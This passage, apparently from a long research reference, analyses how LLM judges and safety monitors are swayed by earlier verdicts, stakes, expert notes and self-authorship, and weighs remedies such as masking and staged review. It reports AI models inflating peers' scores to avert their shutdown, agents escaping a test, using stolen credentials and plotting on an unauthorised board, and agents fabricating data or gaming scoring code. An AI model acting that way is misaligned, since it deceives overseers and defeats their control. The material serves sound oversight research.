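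The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit concludes that models drift towards the prevailing verdict and, on balance, towards "no". But by the paper's formula, "no" became 11 percentage points less likely after a history of mostly "no" verdicts and 10 points less likely after an even history, while "yes" became 5 points more likely after a history of mostly "yes". All three histories produced more approvals. The examples in the paper fit this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected one rude comment ten times out of ten when shown it alone, and accepted it ten times out of ten after a run of mostly rejections.

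If these figures are right, the models were not simply copying their earlier verdicts. The verdicts in the history were all correct, so they may have shown the model what standard to apply. GPT-4.1 Nano gave the code samples an average 13% chance of approval when it saw each one alone, although Temkit had designed a third of them to be clearly good. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore have been corrections, and the 15.3% figure doesn't separate these from harmful changes.

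Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item or, where that is too expensive, mixing items likely to pass with items likely to fail. The evidence for mixing is weak. When three models judged a whole set in one conversation, their verdicts shifted more on average when the items were mixed than when they ran from good to bad. Opposite shifts may have cancelled out in the sorted order, so the comparison doesn't show which order is better.

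### What the verdict will do to the model

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges how their verdicts would affect the model that had written the response. This is the closest of the four experiments to a test of motivated reasoning, because the added sentence gives the judge a possible reason to prefer one verdict but no information about the response.

Three judges labelled 1,520 responses safe or unsafe. The prompt either mentioned no consequences or included one of three sentences, which stated that models with low scores would have to be retrained, that they would be permanently removed from use, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users. The responses ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous. A borderline group included an accurate account of which household chemicals react together that left out the safety advice.

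The table shows the percentage of borderline responses to questions from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, that each judge called unsafe.

| Judge | No stakes | Retraining | Removal | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

Every judge became more lenient on the first safety dataset, but the effect was less consistent on the second, WildGuard, where 16 of the 36 comparisons moved towards leniency, 13 moved towards strictness, and 7 did not move. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two datasets, but averaging the figures in their full tables gives smaller shifts of 0.3 to 2.6 points.

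If the judge were trying to protect the model it was scoring, the sentence about permanent removal should have had the largest effect, but in the table it never did. Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of wide release to make judges stricter, and they call it a paradox that judges became more lenient. The leniency would make sense if the judge favoured the model, since wide release is the model's reward for a high score. But the experiment had no equally prominent control sentence without stakes, so any notice headed "important context" might have had the same effect.

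Only the DeepSeek-R1 judge wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 judgements found no mention of the stakes. Gupta and colleagues conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. Marioriyad and colleagues likewise found that judges' explanations never mentioned the labels that had influenced them.

A count of exactly zero is surprising, however. The search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of dangerous content, even if the judge ignored the stakes. The search is worth checking. Even if the judge never mentioned the stakes, that doesn't establish motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense. To show that, researchers would need to compare which evidence the judge cited, and how it described the same response, with and without the stakes.

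Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research that is more suggestive of a preference. In that research, models inflated weak peers' scores to keep them above a shutdown threshold, and sometimes pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were watching.

### Endorsements from readers and other judges

Decision models write no text, so a developer can't ask them for their evidence first. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested three such models on pairs of jokes and other short texts, chatbot responses, and summaries. They told each model that 80% of previous readers had preferred one text and 20% the other, then swapped the two figures. They also instructed the model to judge only the texts, because the feedback was separate metadata.

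The table shows how often the swap changed the model's choice, and how often the choice changed when the researchers simply repeated a request.

| Judge | Humour | Helpfulness | Summaries | Repeated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 22.0% | 18.3% | 16.2% | 1.7–3.2% |
| Clef Flash | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.5% | 2.7–3.2% |
| Perplexity Decider | 40.4% | 27.1% | 34.2% | under 0.1% |

Perplexity Decider was both the most repeatable judge and the most easily swayed.

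An earlier automated judge's opinion moved probabilities in these comparisons by at most 5 percentage points, compared with up to 28 for readers' opinions. It mattered more when the models scored one text at a time. Telling the models that an earlier judge had rated a text near the top of the scale, rather than near the bottom, raised Perplexity Decider's humour score by 19% of the full scale and Jev's helpfulness score by 12%.

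The endorsements changed choices much more than they reduced agreement with people. Compared with a prompt whose feedback read "Not provided", they lowered Perplexity Decider's agreement by about 5 or 6 points on humour and summaries, and had smaller effects elsewhere. Agrawal and Mamidi assigned the endorsements without regard to quality, so about half of them favoured the better text, and the changes that raised agreement partly offset those that lowered it.

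### Leaving the cue out

The case for masking is straightforward when a judge only reads. Deleting an irrelevant score, an account of the stakes or a reader's opinion blocks both routes from the cue to the verdict without relying on the judge to obey an instruction. The same case applies to labels that identify who wrote a text. When Agrawal and Mamidi labelled one summary as human-written and the other as AI-written, then swapped the labels, Clef Flash changed its choice on 40% of pairs. The main drawback of masking is that every item needs a fresh conversation, which loses the savings from reusing a shared prompt.

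Masking information also requires removing its whole field, because even a placeholder can change the judge's preference. Adding a feedback field that read "Not provided" moved Jev's preference between two summaries by more than 4 percentage points on average, compared with a prompt without the field.

But some context is evidence. If 80% of readers really did prefer one joke, that figure is strong evidence of which joke people find funnier, which is what the judge has to decide. A judge that never sees the figure will follow its instructions but may be less accurate. A reviewer's comments on an earlier draft can also be useful evidence. A developer can delete "2.5 out of 5" and keep "the summary leaves out the date", so that the next judge can check whether the writer added the date.

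When the earlier opinion is itself a score or label, the developer can keep it out of the prompt and combine it with the new verdict afterwards, weighting each by its past accuracy. The weights must also account for shared mistakes. In the campaign data, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label as the classifier on 66% of the classifier's errors, without having seen that label, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges would be. Another option is sequential unmasking of the earlier score. These four experiments tested neither approach.

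A developer can't hide information that the judge can infer. For example, a model asked to label responses from a well-known safety benchmark may infer that the results will affect another model's release, even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

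## A judge that checks the facts and still defers to a reviewer

Tools let a judge check whether a reviewer's note is true, and they make judges more accurate, but a judge with tools can still defer to a false note. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with and without tools and reports an average gain of 0.13 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. When Brown and colleagues gave false notes to four judges with tools, all four abandoned some correct verdicts, often after confirming for themselves that the agent had succeeded.

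### A note that always disagrees

The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each assessed about 980 AI agent runs from five datasets. Three come from AJ-Bench and cover databases, file systems and web research. The other two are SWE-Bench-Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they work at a command line. For each run, the judges had the agent's full log and could run code, query databases and inspect files.

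Each judge first assessed every run three times without a note, and the majority result counted as its verdict. It then assessed each run three more times with a note in its instructions. The note claimed that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently determined that the agent had succeeded or failed, whichever contradicted the judge's own verdict. Programs supplied the correct answer for most runs, but Shi and colleagues had people label the 156 web-research items.

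The table adds up the counts from all five datasets.

| Judge | Accuracy without note | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38.4% | 64.7% | 62.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 10.7% | 32.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 23.9% | 46.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28.4% | 41.5% | 62.8% |

Brown and colleagues' headline result is that the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, which matches Opus's average when each dataset is weighted equally. Rates on single datasets range from 3% for Sonnet on SWE-Bench-Verified to 77% for Qwen on the database tasks (36 of 47 verdicts).

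The most accurate judge was also the easiest to sway. Sonnet 4.6 looks far more robust, but it produced the runs in SWE-Bench-Verified and Terminal-Bench, and Brown and colleagues suspect that it favoured its own work. On the three AJ-Bench datasets, its harmful flip rate was 21%.

### Two hundred rows and a failing verdict

The database migration from the start of this reference is one of these runs. When it was given no note, the judge counted 200 new rows, checked the required fields, compared some records with the originals, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.99.

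With the note, which here claimed that an expert had independently verified the failure, the judge ran the same checks and got the same results. It then tried to reconcile them with the expert's claim and ran three more checks, which also showed a successful migration. It still wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and marked the run as failed.

Five of the six entries in the judge's evidence list described a successful migration. The sixth was the expert's claim, with a remark that it contradicted the database. Like the fact-checking judges that listed opposing evidence and ignored it, this judge recorded the right observations and overrode them. An evidence lock might not have helped either, because the judge had copied the expert's claim into its record, and the final call would have received it from there.

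If a judge is 99% sure the agent succeeded and an independent expert says it failed, the judge should fail the run only if the expert is right more than 99% of the time. This follows from the odds calculation given earlier.

However, the judges were right on only about three-quarters of all runs, so their confidence may often be too high. Given that record, a judge would have good reason to defer on a typical run to an expert who is right 90% of the time. Deferring in the migration case was more clearly a mistake because the judge could count the rows.

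### Three ways to end up agreeing with the note

To find out why verdicts changed, Brown and colleagues had three language models compare a judge's runs with and without the note and vote for one of three causes.

In over-trust, the judge investigates properly and reaches the right conclusion, then reverses it, as it did in the migration example. Sometimes it also reinterprets its evidence to fit the note. In one web-research task, an agent called a Chinese fiddle in the Metropolitan Museum a "huqin", while the museum calls it an "erhu", a type of huqin. The judge treated this as a minor inaccuracy without the note and as a factual error with it. Subjects in studies by the legal scholar Dan Simon similarly reinterpreted ambiguous evidence once they favoured one side.

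A judge hallucinates when it invents a reason for its verdict. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted all nine files into the right folders, but failed the agent on the theory that a grading program would look in a different directory.

In under-investigation, the judge stops checking too soon. An agent that was asked to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees instead made up a table of 12. When the judge had no note, it counted the real employees and rated the work 25% complete. When it had a note claiming success, it looked only at the 12 invented rows and rated the work 95% complete.

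Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's, while the other two judges' failures were spread more evenly across causes. These shares are probably too low. Three people independently classified 97 of the flips, and by majority they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The models had classified 26 of the same flips as hallucinations, while the people classified only 9 that way.

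Hiding the note until the judge has recorded its observations could prevent under-investigation and hallucination, because in both cases the note affects the verdict indirectly, through the evidence record. The remedy doesn't address the note's direct effect on the verdict, which is mostly how over-trust occurs.

### The wording and source of the note

Judges abandoned an average of 11% of their correct verdicts even when a reviewer admitted to only skimming the run and thought the agent might not have finished. The average was 31% with the confident expert's note. Both averages weight each combination of judge and dataset equally.

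To find out which features of a note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet some failed runs and a list of seven or nine types of error, and asked which types each run contained. They then added a note about those errors and measured the share of previously unmarked errors that Sonnet now marked. If Sonnet had left five unmarked and the note led it to mark three of them, the effect was 60%.

Notes asserting that the errors were present had an effect of 46% to 65%, while notes asking the judge to check for them had an effect of 22% to 24%. Notes using the word "definitely" had an effect of 62%, compared with 22% for "possibly". Attributing the claim to a domain expert produced an effect of 80%, compared with 62% for no source, 54% for an automated checker and 38% for an earlier LLM judge. Because nobody had established which errors each run contained, these figures measure how far the notes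 moved the judge but not how often they misled it.

Judges were also easier to mislead into failing good work than into passing bad work. In web research, a false claim of failure overturned 53% of correct passes, while a false claim of success overturned 14% of correct fails. The pattern held on three other datasets but reversed on SWE-Bench-Verified, where the rates were 21% and 36% respectively.

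### Effort and deference

Longer investigations went with fewer harmful flips for the two open-weight judges (correlations of -0.27 and -0.12) but with more for Opus and Sonnet (0.21 and 0.23).

This doesn't show that investigating makes Claude models more deferential. Brown and colleagues didn't control how long the judges worked, and difficult runs may both take longer to judge and leave more room for doubt. The note can also cause the extra work, as it did in the migration, where the judge kept checking because its findings contradicted the expert.

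More reasoning can help when a model doesn't yet know the answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), users insisted on wrong answers to hard logic puzzles. Two models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 19.2% and 12.5% of conversations with reasoning off, and in none with maximum reasoning. Across the eight models studied, most concessions on hard problems came from models that couldn't reliably solve them. The Claude judges had usually found the right answer before deferring, so more reasoning would address a problem they didn't have. Reasoning may even make a model more likely to defer to authority. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), the reasoning versions of Qwen 3 did better on medical questions but were especially vulnerable to wrong suggestions from a supposed expert.

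### Four attempts at a remedy

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet:

- A one-line warning told the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion.
- A checklist made the judge work out the task's requirements, cite something it had observed for each one, and pass the run only if it had evidence for all of them.
- A page of guidelines, distilled from the judge's past mistakes, included advice to verify claims and ignore earlier verdicts.
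- A second call, without tools, reviewed each failing verdict and overturned it if the judge had cited no specific failure.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |
| Cited evidence | 16% | 19% |
| Guidelines | 8% | 13% |
| Review of failing verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The cited-evidence checklist is the closest test of recording observations before a verdict, and it did little. Brown and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the fall from 18% to 16% could be due to chance. Helpful flips fell much further. The result makes sense if the main problem is over-trust, because a judge that already has the right evidence gains little from being told to collect it. The note stayed in the prompt throughout, so the checklist did not test masking.

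The warning worked best against harmful flips, but it removed more than half of the helpful ones. It may also work less well in practice, because Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

### When withholding the note is better

Let *a* be the judge's accuracy without the note, *h* the harmful flip rate and *g* the helpful flip rate. With the note, the judge keeps a share 1 − *h* of its correct verdicts and corrects a share *g* of its wrong ones, so its accuracy is

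a(1 − h) + (1 − a)g

Withholding the note gives accuracy *a*. That is better when the note would lose more correct verdicts than it gained, or ah > (1 − a)g, which rearranges to

a > g / (g + h)

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) derives the same condition in another form. Disagreement helps only if a model changes its wrong answers more than a/(1 − a) times as often as its right ones, where a is the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that means more than nine times as often.

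With no remedy, Sonnet's rates of 18% and 30% put the break-even point at 62.5%. Its accuracy without the note was 74.7%, which is above that point, so by these figures the note lowers its accuracy to 68.8%. The warning raises that to 74.0%, the guidelines to 72.0% and the review of failing verdicts to 70.1%, while the cited-evidence checklist lowers it to 67.6%. No remedy does as well as deleting the note. Brown and colleagues don't report Sonnet's accuracy with a remedy but no note, so these figures assume it would still be 74.7%.

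For Sonnet, however, the full counts imply flip rates of 10.7% and 32.8%, and Brown and colleagues don't explain why these differ from the rates in the remedy test. These rates put the break-even point at 75.5%, just above Sonnet's accuracy, so the note made almost no difference overall. The other three judges' accuracy was well above their break-even points of 62.7% for Opus, 65.9% for Qwen and 59.4% for GPT-OSS.

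All of these figures depend on the reviewer's note always opposing the judge. For Opus, this made the note right in only 24% of runs, and a developer would hope for a more accurate reviewer.

Suppose instead that a reviewer is right with probability *r* on every run, whether or not the judge is, and that notes agreeing with the judge change nothing. Then a(1 − r)h of the judge's verdicts change from right to wrong, and (1 − a)rg change from wrong to right. By Brown and colleagues' counts, showing the note would improve accuracy if the reviewer were right more than 66% of the time for Opus, 62% for GPT-OSS, 57% for Qwen and 49% for Sonnet. A reviewer who was right 80% of the time would raise Opus's accuracy from 76.3% to about 83%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because reviewers and judges tend to miss the same things. Still, whether notes help a judge can depend on how reliable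 the reviewer is.

### Calibrating the judge or masking the note

Brown and colleagues argue against hiding earlier opinions from judges. They want judges to treat a note as a reason to investigate and to accept it only if the evidence supports it. They attribute about a third of the helpful flips to better investigation. In one case, an agent claimed that the film director Ari Aster's list of favourite films included *Fanny and Alexander*. The website blocked the judge, which assumed the claim was plausible and passed the run. When given a note saying the run had failed, the judge found an archived copy of the list, saw that the film wasn't on it, and correctly failed the run.

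One of the three runs without a note had also failed the agent, which weakens the example. Where the note did prompt a useful check, a neutral request to look again might have done the same, but Brown and colleagues didn't test one. A developer could also turn the reviewer's verdict into a question, such as "Is every film on the list?" In the error-marking experiment, requests to check influenced Sonnet much less than assertions did, though it is unknown whether the requests made it more accurate.

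The larger problem is that nobody has a reliable way to produce calibration. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested instructions telling models not to defer to users. The instructions also made models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, and in frontier models the two effects were closely correlated (0.87). Brown and colleagues' warning had a similar side effect.

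Tang and Lin's results suggest that it may help to tell models to change an answer only if the text in front of them supports the change. When an expert had argued for a wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4 switched to it 20.2% of the time with this instruction and 24.7% without it. When the expert had argued for the right answer, the instruction did not reduce switching (61.5% with it and 57.7% without), but that comparison covers only 26 questions.

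Masking avoids the need for such instructions, which can backfire. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two models to settle 60 disputes between a user and someone else. GPT-4.1 favoured the user, but when told not to be sycophantic it favoured the other person. It did better when shown the answer of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's, but it still accepted that answer more often when it favoured the user (83% of the time) than when it didn't (76%). Passing a masked judge's verdict to a second judge that can see the note may therefore bring back some of the bias.

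For now, it is safer to mask a note of unknown quality. The case for showing it is stronger when the developer has measured the reviewer's accuracy, or when the note identifies a specific fault that the judge can check.

### Recording a verdict before the note appears

As a compromise, the judge could investigate and record a verdict before it sees the note, then revise that verdict if it gives a reason. The forensic worksheet's designers would have handled the computer's ranking in the Mayfield case this way. Brown and colleagues didn't test this compromise. Their judges gave verdicts without the note in separate runs and never saw those verdicts again.

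The closest evidence comes from a simpler task. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a small model, Gemma 3 12B, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had chosen the other latitude. Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time when it could see its first choice and 85.0% of the time when the researchers hid it.

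Seeing its earlier answer therefore made Gemma much harder to sway, but that doesn't show its judgement was good. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was far below what Bayes' rule would recommend when the answer was hidden, and slightly above it when the answer was visible. The visible answer also made Gemma overconfident when there was no advice. This overconfidence had partly offset Gemma's overreaction to opposing advice, and the two biases might not offset each other for another model or task.

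Recording an answer first is also not enough to prevent deference. Tang and Lin's models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medical, scientific and legal texts, then saw their own answer alongside an expert's disagreement, given without reasons. The five models in the main test still lost between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points of accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8, in a smaller test, lost none, but it rarely changed its answer. The losses might have been larger if the models had not been shown their first answers.

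Recording a verdict can also make a judge too reluctant to change it. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had a judge solve a task before seeing another system's answer, and accept that answer only if it matched. On one task, the judge had been accepting more than 90% of the answers despite a defect it had noticed, and the new procedure cut the acceptance rate to zero. On another task, the judge's own solution was wrong, so the procedure rewarded answers that repeated its mistake. A judge allowed to revise its verdict would be less rigid, but if that verdict is wrong, the judge must still be willing to change it when a reviewer's note is correct.

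## Safety monitors that read the records of AI agents

A safety monitor may read the same log as the judge of the database migration. The judge decides whether all 200 rows arrived, while the monitor looks for anything the agent did along the way that its user would object to, such as copying customer data elsewhere or reporting a check that it never ran. Such actions can warrant a flag even if the agent finishes its task.

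### How monitoring differs from grading

Monitors often have far more to read than graders do. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported on an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes three investigators who had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 transcripts, roughly as much text as 10,000 novels. They had AI models do much of the reading.

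Misconduct is also rare, so even a good monitor's flags can be mostly false. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) ran several models on agent logs that people had labelled. When the strongest models wrongly flagged 5% of clean logs, they caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding a capability). Suppose a monitor with that false-alarm rate catches 80% of misconduct and is run on 100,000 logs, ten of which contain misconduct. It catches eight and wrongly flags about 5,000 clean logs, so only about one flag in 600 is right.

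The records contain the agent's own account as well as its actions. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes OpenAI's monitor for these agents, which reads both the agent's tool use and its reasoning. The reasoning can be the best evidence available. In one log that Hall and Thompson discuss, an agent wrote that its change to the scoring code would make every submission look correct, and every model they tested flagged it.

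An agent's account can leave out what influenced it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that hints designed to provoke sycophancy swayed models 45.5% of the time, and that models acknowledged them only 43.6% of the time. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them made no clear difference.

A monitor's verdict is usually provisional. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a process in which monitors read transcripts after the agents have acted, and human reviewers then examine what the monitors flag and decide how to respond.

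### Thoughts first, then a score

A typical monitor prompt calls for written thoughts and then a suspicion score from 0 to 100. For the migration, a developer might write:

> Here is the log of an AI agent that was asked to move 200 rows into a new database. Write your thoughts on whether it did anything its user would object to. Then give a suspicion score from 0 (certainly harmless) to 100 (certainly misconduct).

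The monitor writes its thoughts before its score, but those thoughts can include more than observations. "The agent deleted the old table, probably to hide missing rows" combines an action from the log with a guess about motive, and the score is then based on both. The developer could instead ask the monitor to list the agent's actions, with the log line that shows each one, and to comment on motive only after the list is complete. Any misleading cues in the prompt would still be there.

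Some prompts put the score before the explanation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code from 1 to 10 and then briefly explain the rating, so the visible explanation couldn't affect the rating.

More reasoning before the verdict doesn't reliably improve a monitor. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), monitors read the early steps of an agent's work, before any openly unethical action, and predicted whether one would follow. Switching on reasoning lowered the average F1 score of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 0.208 and that of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B by 0.082.

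Without reasoning, the smaller model scored 0.667 in all five subject areas. This is less informative than it looks, because a monitor that flagged every record would get exactly that score when half the records are bad. The larger model's drop is harder to dismiss, though predicting misconduct from a partial record is a different task from finding it in a complete one. Human annotators averaged 0.907 after the researchers removed those who scored below 0.3.

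### Tools that collect quotations first

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has a judge that first extracts highlights and citations from a transcript, then bases its analysis on them, according to HackerNoon's *Accelerating the Frontier*. The transcript comes from a conversation that an auditor model, given a short "seed" instruction, stages with the model under test. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the judge scores the transcript once it is complete. Anthropic's published pipeline diagram places this scoring after the extraction and shows ratings from 0 to 1 on scales such as deception and sycophancy.

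HackerNoon credits the extraction step with substantially reducing invented details. That doesn't necessarily help a judge resist a misleading opinion, because the judge can quote accurately and still choose only the passages that fit what it expects. Citations also need to be checked. Software can confirm that the quoted words occur in the transcript, as it did in Fox and colleagues' pipeline for clinical notes, but this check won't reveal a passage the judge left out.

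The seed instruction could bias the judge. In one of Meridian Labs' examples, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode and tries to get the other model to support destructive plans. A judge that saw this instruction would have a particular fault to look for before it read the conversation. The auditor is also told to rewind freely whenever the other model declines. If the judge saw only the final version of the conversation, it could treat a reply that took ten attempts as the model's usual behaviour. A developer could guard against both problems by showing the judge every attempt and withholding the seed until it had recorded its observations.

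These choices matter because Petri is widely used. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and *Petri*, the post that introduced the tool, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Sonnet 4.5 with an early version. The institute's red team now develops Petri with the nonprofit Meridian Labs, whose *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 built-in seeds. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Meridian Labs also hosts Scout, a tool for scanning transcripts. Because Petri's judge works on finished transcripts, researchers could rerun the judge on the same conversation with and without a misleading cue.

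OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to what the system finds. Activation probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, so they produce a signal but no quotations to check against the log.

Adding layers of monitoring doesn't by itself separate observation from verdict. If each layer passes on only the cases it finds suspicious, the next layer can infer the earlier verdict from receiving the case at all. To hide that verdict, the developer would have to delete the earlier score and also mix in cases that the earlier layer had cleared.

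A locked final stage may do better on long records than it did in Singh's comparisons of chatbot answers. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that monitors did at least as well as the alternatives when they first extracted relevant passages and then judged only those passages.

### Monitors that judge their own actions

Developers sometimes have an agent monitor itself, for example by asking it to review code it has just written. Khullar and colleagues tested whether a model rates an action more favourably when the conversation implies that the model took it. They compared three formats:

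- The action appears in a new conversation, as material supplied by the user.
- The model produces the action and rates it in the same answer.
- The model rates the action in reply to a follow-up question.

In one test, GPT-5 wrote fixes for bugs in real software and rated them, and the software's own tests determined which fixes worked. Khullar and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated the fixes in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated them in reply to a follow-up question, and 0.89 when it rated them in the same answer. Rating fixes in the original conversation raised the ratings of broken fixes more than those of working ones, so a stricter threshold wouldn't fully correct the problem.

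The same bias affected safety judgements. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when the conversation implied that they had written it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

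In a new conversation, average ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the code's author. Removing the author's name would therefore do little to reduce the bias, but moving the action to a new conversation helps. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

A developer who tested a monitor only on other models' actions could easily miss the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's fixes in the formats that had misled GPT-5, so such a test would have made these formats look safe. Models recognising their own work can't be the whole explanation, because some models were also more lenient in computer-use scenarios that they had not produced.

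A model may be lenient because it continues in line with what it has already written, so this leniency doesn't show that the models were protecting themselves. Khullar and colleagues point out that the leniency resembles collusion but occurs in models that are very unlikely to be scheming, so it isn't decisive evidence of scheming.

The remedy, a new conversation, both splits the work into separate calls and hides the exchange in which the model chose its action. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, and the monitor never wrote down observations before its rating. The tasks were also short, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the case for a new conversation is strong. Its main drawback is that it takes more computation, since a follow-up question can reuse what the agent has already computed.

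### Taking the agent's word for it

A separate monitor can still adopt the agent's point of view. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to read transcripts, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" under review.

Albergotti describes a case where an analysis model did not clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second model then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board". The board was an unauthorised message board where the agents were plotting together. The second model made the assessment worse by treating the agents' approval of one another as permission.

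This is evidence that the problem occurs in real investigations, but it doesn't show how often. METR was trying to find out what had happened, and the published examples don't compare the same transcript with and without the agent's explanation.

Deleting that explanation would often remove the best evidence of intent. Sequential unmasking would keep it but show it to the monitor later. The monitor would first record what the agent did, based on the task, the commands and their results, and only then see the agent's reasoning and messages. It might therefore record "used another person's credentials" before reading that the board had approved.

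No published controlled test appears to have measured anchoring or sycophancy in a safety monitor with and without staging. Khullar and colleagues tested how leniently a monitor judges its own actions. Brown and colleagues planted false opinions, but their judges were deciding whether an agent had finished its task.

A direct test would use logs with and without misconduct, and add an earlier reviewer's opinion that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each monitor would judge every log in one call, in two calls with the opinion always visible, and in two calls with the opinion hidden from the first call. The researchers would need to adjust the results for realistic rates of misconduct. In the earlier example, a procedure that caught all ten cases instead of eight but raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 6% would send reviewers about 1,000 more clean logs.

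### What the human reviewer sees

A monitor's flag can also bias the human who reviews it. GovAI describes the handover from monitor to human reviewer but does not measure anchoring, so this effect is an inference. If the monitor scores the migration 90 out of 100 and writes that the agent "deleted the backup to cover its tracks", the reviewer may go straight to the deletion and miss an earlier message in which the user asked for it. The score can also mislead, because 90 out of 100 doesn't mean a 90% chance of misconduct. When misconduct is very rare, the true chance could be far lower.

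A reviewer may also develop the opposite bias. After dismissing hundreds of false alarms, they may expect the next flag to be false too and read an ambiguous action as innocent.

GovAI recommends that companies report two figures for synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions: the share that the monitoring system sends to human reviewers, and the share of those that the reviewers escalate. The second figure would show whether reviewers dismiss real problems. But a reviewer who believed every flag would score 100%, so companies would also need to send reviewers some clean logs with false flags.

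The public figures that GovAI examined aren't enough to answer this question. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged attacks passed later filters and reached a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. The employees' independence is useful because the monitor's flags couldn't have influenced their judgment, but GovAI objects that they may have noticed only the obvious cases.

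When a log runs to millions of tokens, the reviewer needs the monitor to show where to look, but can read the passages it picks out before seeing its opinion of them. The reviewer could receive the task, the relevant lines and enough of the surrounding log to understand them, write down what the agent did, and only then see the monitor's score and explanation. Some of the passages should come from logs that the monitor had cleared, so that reviewers can't infer the verdict from a passage's presence in the queue. To measure how much the score anchors reviewers, a company could give different reviewers the same passage with a high score, a low score or no score, and compare how often they escalate it.
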